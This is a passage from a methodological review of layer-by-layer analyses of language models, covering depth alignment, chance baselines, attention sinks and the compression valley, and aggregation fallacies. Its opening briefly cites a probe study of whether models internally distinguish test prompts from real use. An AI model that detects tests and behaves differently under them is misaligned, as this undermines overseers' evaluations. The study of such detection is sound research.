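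The choice of token positions should stay the same throughout. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked for a signal that separates test prompts from prompts in real use. Manek built the probe at the position of an answer letter, A or B, but scored new prompts by averaging over every token except the start marker. As Manek notes, this means a higher score can't be read as "more like a test". The scores only measure how well the probe separates the two groups.

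### Put the models on one depth axis

A scan of a four-layer model gives readings at relative depths 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while a scan of a 32-layer model gives one about every 0.03. Layer 2 of the small model spans depths 0.25 to 0.5, which correspond to layers 9 to 16 of the large one. If the small model peaks at layer 2 and the large one peaks anywhere in that range, they agree as closely as a four-layer scan can measure. A four-layer model therefore can't support a claim that something happens "40% of the way through".

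Studies also define relative depth differently. Manek divides the layer number by the number of layers. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, divides the layer number, counted from zero, by the number of layers minus one. Layer 2 of 4 and layer 16 of 32 are both at 0.5 under Manek's formula, but at 0.33 and 0.48 under Eliasof's. The choice of formula hardly matters for deep models, but it can create or remove a mismatch between a tiny model and a larger one.

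*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) puts models of different depths on a shared grid of 50 points by interpolating between layers. Interpolation is reasonable for models with dozens of layers, but for a four-layer model it would draw a smooth curve through only four measurements, so the plot should show the measured points.

The best evidence for aligning models by relative depth comes from Csordás and colleagues. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's vectors. The best matches were between layers at about the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. The result covers only one pair of models from one family, and the method needs a shared tokenizer.

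Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns a token's vector in Pythia models of several sizes. The first and last layers turned it by close to 90 degrees at every size. The middle layers turned it much less, by about 26 degrees in the 24-layer Pythia-410M, and this angle was smaller in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

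Relative depth can pair the wrong layers. The first layer of a four-layer model has a relative depth of 0.25, which matches it with layer 8 of a 32-layer model, an ordinary middle layer. A sensible compromise is to match the first and last layers by counting from each end and to use relative depth only for the middle layers. Measurements of change per layer also need to be multiplied by the number of layers, or deeper models will seem to do less.

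Even within one family, a peak may not stay at a fixed relative depth. In Manek's study of Qwen 2.5, the probe worked best at a relative depth of 0.96 in the 1.5B model and 0.02 in the 14B model. Csordás and colleagues matched the layers of the same two models at equal relative depths. Both results can be correct, because the vectors can correspond overall even when the best layer for one probe differs between the models.

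But in the 14B model, the probe may just be detecting which words the prompts use, rather than the result of any processing. That model has 48 layers, so 0.02 is the first layer. Manek takes each reading before the layer's attention runs, so the first reading contains only the token embeddings. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent the overall context earlier, but token embeddings contain no context.

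### Set the baselines

Shuffling the words of each prompt would test this. An average over embeddings doesn't depend on word order, so a probe that relies on that average would do equally well on shuffled text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used this baseline when measuring how similarly different models represent the same sentences. At the first layer, the models' representations were almost as similar for shuffled sentences as for intact ones, but the similarity for shuffled sentences declined in later layers. Without this baseline, a high value at the first layer would have looked like evidence that the models represent meaning similarly.

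An untrained model with the same design is another useful baseline, because any pattern in its curve comes from the architecture or the measurement rather than from learning. Researchers can use Pythia's first checkpoint for this, and for other families they can give the model random weights. Probes also need a baseline trained on shuffled labels. Houghton and colleagues' probe for whether a word was a noun or a verb scored 94% with the real labels and 50% with shuffled ones.

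Chance levels can change with model size. Houghton and colleagues measure what fraction of a vector's squared length lies within a small set of directions. If the directions are random, the expected fraction is r/d, where r is the number of directions and d is the width of the vectors. With three directions, this is 0.023 in a model 128 wide and 0.0015 in one 2,048 wide. On a plot without chance levels, a measured fraction of 0.02 would look the same for both models, although it is slightly below chance in the small one and nearly 14 times chance in the large one.

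*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports a similar problem with scores for how alike two models' representations are. A common score, CKA (centred kernel alignment), is above zero even for unrelated vectors, and this chance level grows with the ratio of vector width to number of samples. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further. Deeper models have more chances of a high score, because two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, while two four-layer models have 16. A scan that reports each model's best layer has the same problem on a smaller scale.

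Their remedy is to shuffle which input in one model goes with which in the other, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this 200 times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the real score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose two large models score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two small ones score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.38, so the small models are the better match.

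Gröger and colleagues applied this to the earlier claim that language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. The correlation between CKA and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for a score based on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The chance level of that score depends on the number of neighbours and samples rather than width, which makes it a better choice for comparing models of different sizes.

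Some measurements have no obvious chance level. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, divides each curve by its value at the first layer, so every curve starts at 1. This makes the shapes comparable, but every point then depends on the value at the first layer, which Liu and colleagues found to be unlike most other layers in language models.

### Report the spread

An error bar has to match the scope of the claim. With 10,000 prompts and two models, a researcher can measure the average for those two models very precisely and still know little about a third. To generalise to other models, they need to average within each model first and then measure how much the models differ. A difference between model sizes should also be larger than the spread between seeds in the small models.

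Even a correct average over models can be far from almost all of them. The mean peak depth of Manek's six Qwen 2.5 models is 0.48, but only the 7B model peaks within 0.1 of it. Plotting each model's curve behind the mean makes the mismatch easy to see.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) shows how to report an inconclusive scan. It uses 128 prompts to compare attitude prompts with control prompts at five relative depths. The largest difference in Qwen was −0.286 at a depth of 0.75, which might have looked like a finding if plotted alone. But every 95% interval included zero, and the depth and direction of the differences varied across models, so the study claims no common pattern.

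### Deleting and swapping layers

In one of the broadest scans of ablation effects, Lad and colleagues removed each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In a separate test, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. For both tests, they compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of general text.

When layers were deleted or swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining. This range can't include changes to the first layer, since removing or moving it was catastrophic in every model. Changes to the last layers also did more harm than changes in the middle. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less damage than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gave some earlier support for the first layer's special role, reporting in 2023 that deleting any other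 layer barely affected performance.

The percentages are hard to compare between sizes. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48, so deleting one layer removes four times as large a share of the smaller model. The same shape, with sensitive ends and a robust middle, recurs across both families, and this is more informative than the percentages.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other layer curves to propose four stages of processing:

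| Stage | Proposed job | Pattern in the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization, in the first layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | High sensitivity to deletion, with attention mostly on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering, up to about the middle | Build up meaning in context | Probes for word meaning improve while predictions stay spread out |
| Prediction ensembling, from about the middle | Turn this information into candidate next words | Predictions narrow, and neurons that promote particular words become more common, up to about 85% of depth |
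| Residual sharpening, in the last layers | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular words become common, and MLP outputs grow |

A later version of the study added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, for a total of 16 models in five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The curves that the stages are based on look broadly similar across these models, but the main deletion and swapping results still cover only GPT-2 and Pythia.

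The stages are an interpretation of the curves, and Lad and colleagues call them a hypothesis. They tested the last stage, sharpening, more directly by running a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made the model's predictions more certain, as sharpening would.

Csordás and colleagues also found a change near the midpoint, using a different method. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the first half had a large effect on the processing of later tokens, while skipping layers in the second half had little. They used only ten maths problems for most of these results, but a change around the middle is more credible because the two methods agree.

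The stages are hard to test in a tiny model. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may contain several stages, so almost any result from a four-layer model would be compatible with their account.

### A dip in effective rank

Eliasof's study, from November 2026, has more checks than most layer scans. It covers 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof takes the vectors at all token positions, subtracts their mean, and finds what share pᵢ of the remaining variation lies along each independent direction. The effective rank is

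exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

The effective rank is 4 if four directions have equal shares, and about 1.2 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

In all 14 models, the effective rank falls to a minimum inside the network and then rises. The minimum lies between the two ends in 99.97% of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. These curves have only five points, so if the values came in random order, the lowest would still fall between the ends 60% of the time. Any curve with a single lowest point in its interior must also end above that point, so the later rise adds less than it may seem to.

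Eliasof repeated the analysis at nine depths on three larger models, with 299 to 500 examples per benchmark. Every 95% confidence interval for the location of the minimum was narrower than 0.05. Since the nine depths are about 0.125 apart, resampling the prompts nearly always gave the same depth, but the true minimum could still be a layer or more away.

The minimum can also be far from the middle. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is at a relative depth of about 0.11 (the fourth of 28 layers), while the model's preference for the correct answer is clearest at about 0.74.

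Rewording the instructions, reordering the answers or replacing some of them never moved the minimum effective rank to another layer. The dip also does not depend on asking the model to choose an answer. When the prompt told the model to inspect the options instead, the layers with low effective rank overlapped almost perfectly with the original ones, at 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.993 to 1.000).

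Eliasof also measured Pythia-410M at five points in training. The curve was nearly flat at initialisation, and the dip appeared and deepened during training. This is good evidence that the architecture alone does not produce the dip.

The first token is a more serious concern. Eliasof leaves out the embeddings but describes no step that removes the first token. If that token's vector is far longer than the others, it can push the effective rank close to 1 by itself. The flat curve at initialisation does not rule this out, because training could also produce the long vector.

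Eliasof repeated the analysis with all vectors scaled to the same length, and 91.3% of cases still had an interior minimum. But the scaling comes after subtracting the mean, when one very long vector may already have distorted the others. In a 100-token prompt with one vector of length 5,000 and 99 of length 10, the mean has a length of about 50, and subtracting it leaves the 99 shorter vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. Dropping the first token before any other step would be a cleaner test.

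Interventions give little reason to single out the layer at the minimum. Eliasof removed all but the strongest directions at different layers of two models and measured how much this disrupted the relations between answer options at the last layer. The disruption was greatest within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 settings. Near the minimum, random noise of the same size was at least as disruptive as keeping only a quarter of the directions, and about as disruptive as keeping half.

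Patterns in other averages also recur across models. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between hidden states resemble distances along the branches of a tree. The last layer was more tree-like than the middle layers for every combination of model and text type, though the size of the difference varied a lot.

This kind of agreement supports a claim about averages, so someone who runs the same measurement on a similar model can expect a curve of roughly the same shape. It is much weaker evidence about individual tokens. Lad and colleagues caution that their stages describe aggregate trends and that single tokens may follow different paths through the network.

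## When a single token shapes the whole layer curve

Evidence supports the worry about the first token in Eliasof's study. In February 2025, one group reported that a measure called matrix-based entropy drops in the middle layers of many language models, and attributed the drop to the model compressing information. Eight months later, a second group, with two of the same members, showed that the first token's vector can force this drop by itself.

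### The compression valley

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely a prompt's token vectors spread at each layer. To compute this, stack the vectors from one layer into a matrix X, with one row per token. The singular values of X, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, describe the spread along a set of perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much of the vectors' total squared length as any single direction can, and that amount is σ₁². The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Dividing by the total gives each direction's share, and the entropy comes from the shares:

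pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₖ σₖ²

H(X) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

If all the vectors lie along one line, H is 0. If a prompt has 100 token vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, H is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Eliasof computes effective rank by subtracting the mean vector, applying the same formula, and taking the exponential of the result.

In Pythia-410M, the entropy of Wikipedia text fell in the middle layers and then recovered, a shape now known as the compression valley. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, an older Google model that reads a sentence in both directions, and was flatter in Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper valleys, and the valley also deepened during training.

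Skean and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next token filters out irrelevant detail in its middle layers, and that larger models do this better. Middle layers did better than the last layer on most of 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts, which fits this explanation. Skean and colleagues left the underlying cause of the valley to future work.

People also use prompt entropy to choose layers. In a talk on the paper, Skean (2025) advised developers to measure it to find a model's best layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses it to help choose layers for speculative decoding, a way to generate text faster. If prompt entropy mostly reflects one token, it is a doubtful guide for either purpose.

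### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values inside these models can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, these large values appear in just two fixed dimensions of the vector, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break, and their size hardly depends on the text.

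The same tokens tend to be attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for the large share of attention that models give to the first token even when it has no particular meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to give attention to some token even when none is useful.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations appear and disappear. One or two early blocks add the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding roughly opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP block in layer 7 adds them, and the MLP blocks in the last two layers, 35 and 36, cancel them.

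When each token in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary was tested at the first position, 99.93% developed massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks process it the same way whatever text follows. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger further, to a single input channel of one MLP block.

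The first token's vector therefore has an ordinary length in the early layers, becomes extremely long in the middle layers, and returns to an ordinary length in the last layers. Entropy is high, then low, then high again over roughly the same layers.

### Why one long vector forces the entropy down

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that this is no coincidence. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let θᵢ be the angle between token i's vector and the first token's, and define

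α = (1/R) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ, over all tokens except the first

This number is 0 if the other vectors are all at right angles to the first and 1 if they all lie along it. Their Theorem 1 states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

By definition, σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the vectors have along any one direction. Along the first token's direction, the first token contributes all of M, and each other token contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ, which adds up to αR. So σ₁² is at least M + αR.

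Since the total squared length is M + R, the first direction's share is at least

p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

The entropy is then at most

H(X) ≤ −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) + (1−p) ln(r−1)

where r is the number of non-zero singular values, which can't exceed the number of tokens. The first two terms are the entropy of the split between the first direction and everything else. The third is the most that everything else can add, which happens when the remaining share, 1−p, is spread evenly over the other r−1 directions. As the first token gets longer, p approaches 1 and all three terms approach zero.

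In a prompt with a first token of length 1,000 and 99 other tokens of length 1, M is 1,000,000 and R is 99. Even if the first token is at right angles to all the others, p is 0.9999 and the three terms come to about 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.0005, so the entropy is at most 0.0015 nats. Without the first token, the entropy of the other 99 could reach ln 99, or about 4.6 nats.

The table below repeats the calculation for shorter first-token vectors. In every row, the other 99 vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to the first.

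| Length of first token | Entropy if the other 99 all point the same way | Entropy if the other 99 are all at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |

In the top row, the entropy depends almost entirely on how the other tokens are arranged. In the bottom row, it is nearly zero whether those tokens fill one direction or 99, and the difference is too small to see on a plot with an axis from 0 to 4.6.

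The right-hand column also shows how a false effect of model size could arise. Suppose the first token reaches length 10 in a tiny story model and 1,000 in a large one, while the other tokens are equally spread out in both. The entropy would be 2.98 in the tiny model and 0.0015 in the large one, and a reader could easily conclude that only large models compress text.

Something like this may explain part of the trend in Pythia. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared the largest value in the sink token's vector with its median value. This ratio rises with model size between Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B. That supports the explanation only indirectly, because the entropy depends on how long the sink token's vector is relative to those of other tokens. They also note that the usual cut-offs for a massive activation (above 100, and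 at least 1,000 times the median) don't transfer to smaller models, which have the same pattern at lower values. A researcher who applies those cut-offs to a story model could wrongly conclude that it has no such token.

### Six models and an ablation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran about 7,500 school maths problems through six models: Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. The length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers. Entropy fell at the same point, and attention sinks appeared. In Pythia-410M, the jump came at layer 5 whatever the input.

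They computed correlations between changes from one layer to the next, rather than between the raw curves. This is a stricter test, because two curves that are both high in the middle will correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other. Changes in the first token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. The correlation with the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58 ± 0.25. (The sink rate is the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average.)

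LLaMA3 8B is an extreme outlier. Its first token's vector is already very long at almost every layer, so there are hardly any changes to correlate and the correlation means little. Including this model pulls the average correlation towards zero and widens the spread, even though its first token dominates across more layers than in most models.

Gemma 7B reaches the same result differently. Its token vectors all start out long, and all but the first then shrink. The theorem depends on the ratio of M to R, so a plot of the first token's length alone would not show the cause in this model.

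The ablation is stronger evidence than the correlations. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token and changed nothing else. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others. Entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sink rate, which had been between 0.85 and 1, fell to zero. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, which build up their massive activations in several stages, removing one stage weakened the compression and removing all of them eliminated it. The link to sinks is less reliable, as they report that in some cases sinks remained after the entropy had recovered.

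The units of these figures are a little uncertain. The text gives them in bits, but the captions of similar plots call the entropy normalised, which usually means divided by its maximum. If the units are bits, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to about 1.4 effective directions, so the other tokens would be nearly collapsed too. If the entropy is normalised, 0.5 corresponds to 10 effective directions for a 100-token prompt.

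In either case, the entropy after the ablation doesn't show how the other tokens' vectors are arranged in the normal model. Without a sink, attention shifts to the other tokens, so the heads write different things into those tokens' vectors.

### Three phases of processing

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think that massive activations organise how the model works at different depths, and they don't regard the valley as a measurement error. They propose three phases, with boundaries at about 20% and 85% of depth. In the first, heads spread their attention widely and tokens exchange a lot of information. In the second, the massive activation appears and many heads attend mostly to the first token. The vector that these heads copy from it is close to zero, so they add almost nothing, and mixing between tokens largely stops. In the third, the other tokens' vectors grow until all the vectors are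 similar in length again, and heads attend to specific positions, such as the previous token.

Some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on entropy. A score for how evenly heads spread their attention fell from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers, which reflects a real change in how all the tokens exchange information.

They also connect the phases to performance. Probes trained on each layer's vectors did best between 25% and 75% of the network's depth, while next-word predictions read out with the logit lens kept improving up to the last layer. They argue that classification benefits from compressed vectors and that generating text needs the later expansion. This is plausible, but the second phase covers about two-thirds of the network, so almost any peak near the middle would fall inside it. Middle layers could also be good for classification for reasons unrelated to the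 length of the first token's vector.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the massive activation is essential. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs and recorded each model's largest activation, share of attention sinks and perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
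| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Standard, trained only on predictions with long contexts | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The second and third models kept their sinks with much smaller activations, and the fourth had few sinks and activations ten times larger than usual. Perplexity hardly changed. A model trained under different conditions can learn another way to build sinks. In the LLaMA3 ablation, the sinks disappeared along with the massive activation, but that ablation altered a finished model that had learned to build its sinks from massive activations. Perplexity also doesn't measure classification, so these models don't test the theory's claim that middle layers are good for it.

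### What the valley leaves unknown about the other tokens

A deep valley begins at the layer where the first token's vector becomes much longer than the rest and ends at the layer where the lengths even out again. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the first token's vector grows abruptly at one layer. After that layer, the vector points in almost the same direction for every input, and attention sinks appear in the following layers. A researcher could reasonably compare where these changes occur in a small and a large model, as long as the claim is about the first token.

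The valley is much weaker evidence that the model compresses the content of the prompt. In Pythia-410M's middle layers, the measured entropy nearly equals the upper bound, which assumes that the other tokens are as spread out as possible. But when the first token's vector is long enough, every arrangement of the other tokens gives an entropy close to the bound, as in the bottom row of the first table. The near match therefore doesn't show how spread out the other tokens are.

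An experiment by Skean and colleagues suggests that the other tokens have some influence. When they replaced random tokens in a prompt with copies of other tokens from the same prompt, the entropy of Pythia-410M's middle layers fell sharply. If the first token had dominated completely, this repetition could hardly have changed the curve. Perhaps the first token's vector was long in some of those layers but not long enough to dominate, as in the table's second row.

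Another of their results fits the first-token explanation better than their own. They measured entropy at several points within each layer and found the large drop only after a block's output had joined the residual stream. They attributed this to the residual stream filtering out noise, but the residual stream also holds the massive activation. The normalisation step before each block brings all token vectors to a similar length, so the entropy should recover there even if the model has filtered nothing.

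*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about ordinary tokens. Wang pooled about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts and computed the effective rank of their 1,024-dimensional vectors in Qwen3-0.6B, before and after scaling every vector to the same length.

| Layer | Effective rank, original lengths | Effective rank, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | 1.06 | 308.96 |
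| Last | 192.90 | 192.19 |

The middle layer looks almost completely collapsed when the token vectors keep their original lengths, but it is more spread out than the last layer when they are given equal lengths. The last layer barely changes because Wang read it after the model's final normalisation. This shows that an effective rank near 1 is compatible with tokens that fill hundreds of directions. The comparison covers only two layers of one small model, so it doesn't establish the shape of the whole curve or show that the same reversal happens elsewhere.

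Other studies find no valley. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that effective rank, computed over 16 million tokens in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, rises in the early layers and then stays roughly level.

### Checks for a dominant token

To check whether the first token shapes the curve, a researcher can run the model on the full prompt, delete the first row of X, and recompute the curve. Deleting the token from the prompt instead won't work, because the next token moves into first place and will probably develop a massive activation of its own.

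This check misses dominant tokens in other positions. *House of Cards* (2024) gives an example from Mistral-7B in which the massive activation is at the first full stop rather than the first token. When the prompt begins with the special start-of-text token, the massive activation moves to that token. A script that adds this token for one model but not another could therefore create a difference between them. McClendon and colleagues found that the position can also vary between training seeds, so they locate the token with the largest activations in each model instead of assuming it comes first.

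Scaling every vector to length 1 deals with a long vector wherever it is. Scaling has to come before any other step, including subtracting the mean, and Eliasof's version of this check does not meet this requirement. Scaling also discards real differences in length between ordinary tokens, but this matters little because each block normalises its input anyway. A more serious problem is that scaling leaves directions unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations point in nearly the same direction. If 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt have massive activations, those 20 will still form a tight cluster after scaling and lower the entropy.

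Medians help when each token has its own value, such as the length of its vector. In the example with 99 tokens of length 1 and one of length 1,000, the mean length is about 11 and the median is 1. But matrix-based entropy gives one number per prompt, and taking the median over prompts doesn't help, because every prompt has a first token. If each of 1,000 prompts has an entropy of 0.0015, the median is also 0.0015. Medians can also mislead when they are part of a ratio. McClendon and colleagues observed that the ratio of the largest value to the median can keep rising during training while the largest value falls, because the median falls faster. Plotting the largest value and the median separately is safer.

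The most general check is to leave out one token at a time and recompute the entropy. This finds a dominant token without assuming where it is or why it dominates. It takes 3,200 calculations for a 100-token prompt and a 32-layer model, but a sample of prompts is usually enough. The check can miss dominant tokens when there are two of them. If the first token and a full stop both have vectors of length 1,000 that point the same way, removing either one leaves the entropy below 0.002, so neither appears to matter. The researcher then has to remove all the unusually long vectors together.

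The effect of removing a group of tokens is worth comparing with the effect of removing the same number of other tokens. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) made this comparison for a different measure, intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions that a cloud of vectors locally fills. Earlier work had found that estimates for a model's table of token embeddings grow from 25 in Pythia-410M to 122 in Pythia-12B. Removing one group of tokens lowered the estimates by up to 90% and eliminated the growth with model size, while removing the same number of other tokens raised them. The tokens responsible had unusually short vectors, so a search for long vectors would not have found them.

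## When an average over many tokens describes none of them

An average can mislead even after a dominant token is removed. The remaining tokens may count equally but fall into groups that behave differently, so their mean can be a value that no token has.

### Two groups with the same mean

Suppose a measurement that runs from 0 to 1, such as the probability of the correct next word, is taken at each layer of a 32-layer model. If half of the tokens switch from 0 to 1 at layer 8 and the other half switch at layer 24, the mean is 0 up to layer 7, 0.5 from layer 8 to layer 23, and 1 from layer 24 onwards. The layer-by-layer means would be the same if every token rose to 0.5 at layer 8, stayed there, and rose to 1 at layer 24. In the first case, a researcher should look for two kinds of token, and in the second, for two stages of processing that every token goes through.

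The curve gets smoother with more groups. If an equal share of the tokens switches at each of the 32 layers, the mean rises in a straight line, even though each token jumps at a single layer.

A sharp jump in the mean is more informative than a gradual rise, at least for a measurement with fixed limits. If the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between two layers and no token can rise by more than 1, then more than 60% of the tokens must have risen by at least 0.5 for the average change to reach 0.8. This reasoning doesn't work for measurements without an upper limit, such as vector length, because a single token can produce the whole jump.

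A standard deviation would distinguish the two cases in the first example. At layer 16, it is 0.5 if half of the tokens have switched, and 0 if every token is at 0.5. A histogram for each layer is even better and takes up almost no space.

### Histograms without trajectories

Even a full set of histograms does not determine the token trajectories, because a histogram doesn't record which token has which value. Suppose that at both layer 16 and layer 17, 500 of 1,000 tokens have the value 0 and the other 500 have the value 1. Layer 17 may have left every token's value unchanged, or it may have switched every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. The histograms are the same in both cases, and so is any number calculated from them, including the mean, the median and the standard deviation.

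The totals sometimes narrow the possible overlap between layers. If the correct word ranks first for 70% of prompts at one layer and 80% at the next, it must rank first at both layers for between 50% and 70% of prompts. With 40% at each layer, roughly the logit-lens accuracy in the middle of Qwen2.5-Omni, the overlap could be from 0% to 40%.

Averages at each layer don't show how individual tokens change between layers. For a yes-or-no measurement, a researcher can save a small table for each pair of neighbouring layers, counting how many tokens stayed at 0, stayed at 1, rose and fell. These counts would show whether tokens kept their values or swapped them, but not whether the tokens that rose at layer 5 are the ones that fell at layer 20. That requires each token's values at all the layers.

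### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

Statisticians and social scientists have long known versions of this problem. In 1950, Robinson pointed out in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* that the row and column totals of a two-by-two table do not determine the four numbers inside it. Many studies at the time had only such totals, for states or city districts, and used them to draw conclusions about individuals.

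Robinson's best example comes from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118 across individuals. But the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across nine larger regions. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Someone who had only the state figures could have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other people. Social scientists later named this mistake the ecological fallacy.

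In a layer scan, the layers correspond to Robinson's states. Suppose the mean vector length and the mean probability of the correct word both rise from layer to layer, so the two curves correlate strongly. Within every layer, the tokens with the longest vectors could still have the lowest probabilities.

Simpson's paradox also involves groups, but here the researcher has data on individuals and combines them in a misleading way. *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) gives an invented medical example. Among men, 62% of treated patients survived, compared with 57% of untreated patients. Among women, 44% of treated patients survived, compared with 40% of untreated patients. In the combined data, exactly 50% survived with or without treatment. The benefit disappears because most of the treated patients were women, who survived less often, while most of the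 untreated patients were men. In other cases of Simpson's paradox, the difference reverses.

Splitting the data is sometimes a mistake. Simpson also used the same numbers to describe a pack of cards that a baby had played with. Among the dirty cards, the red ones were slightly more likely than the black ones to be plain cards rather than kings, queens or knaves, and the same was true among the clean cards. The whole pack showed no such link, which is the sensible answer. Choosing between separate and combined figures therefore requires knowing what the groups are, as well as the numbers.

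An ordinary layer curve for one model avoids the paradox because the same tokens are present at every layer. If the measurement rises in every group of tokens, the mean must rise too. Comparisons between models can run into the paradox because researchers often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, and a larger model usually answers more of the hard ones correctly. The table below gives an invented example with 100 easy and 100 hard prompts, using the probability of the correct word, measured halfway through the model.

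| Model | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Mean over all kept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 (90 kept) | 0.20 (10 kept) | 0.74 |
| Large | 0.85 (100 kept) | 0.30 (100 kept) | 0.58 |

The large model has the higher value for both kinds of prompt but the lower mean overall. Using only prompts that both models answer correctly would remove this problem, but the comparison would then cover mostly easy prompts.

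### Features that fire at different layers for different tokens

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how much pooling can hide. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features, and some correspond to recognisable concepts. They usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 5 is the same as one at layer 6.

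Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream vectors from all the layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. This gives every layer the same set of features. For Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 dimensions, the autoencoder has 32,768 features and keeps at most the 32 strongest for each vector.

Because the residual stream carries information forward, they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they calculated how each feature's activity at one token is spread over the layers:

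P(ℓ | t, j) = hⱼ(t, ℓ) / Σ hⱼ(t, ℓ′), summing over all layers ℓ′

Here hⱼ(t, ℓ) is the strength of feature j at token t and layer ℓ. If the feature is active at only one layer for that token, the variance of ℓ is 0. When the tokens are pooled, the variance has two parts:

pooled variance = average variance within a token + variance of the tokens' mean layers

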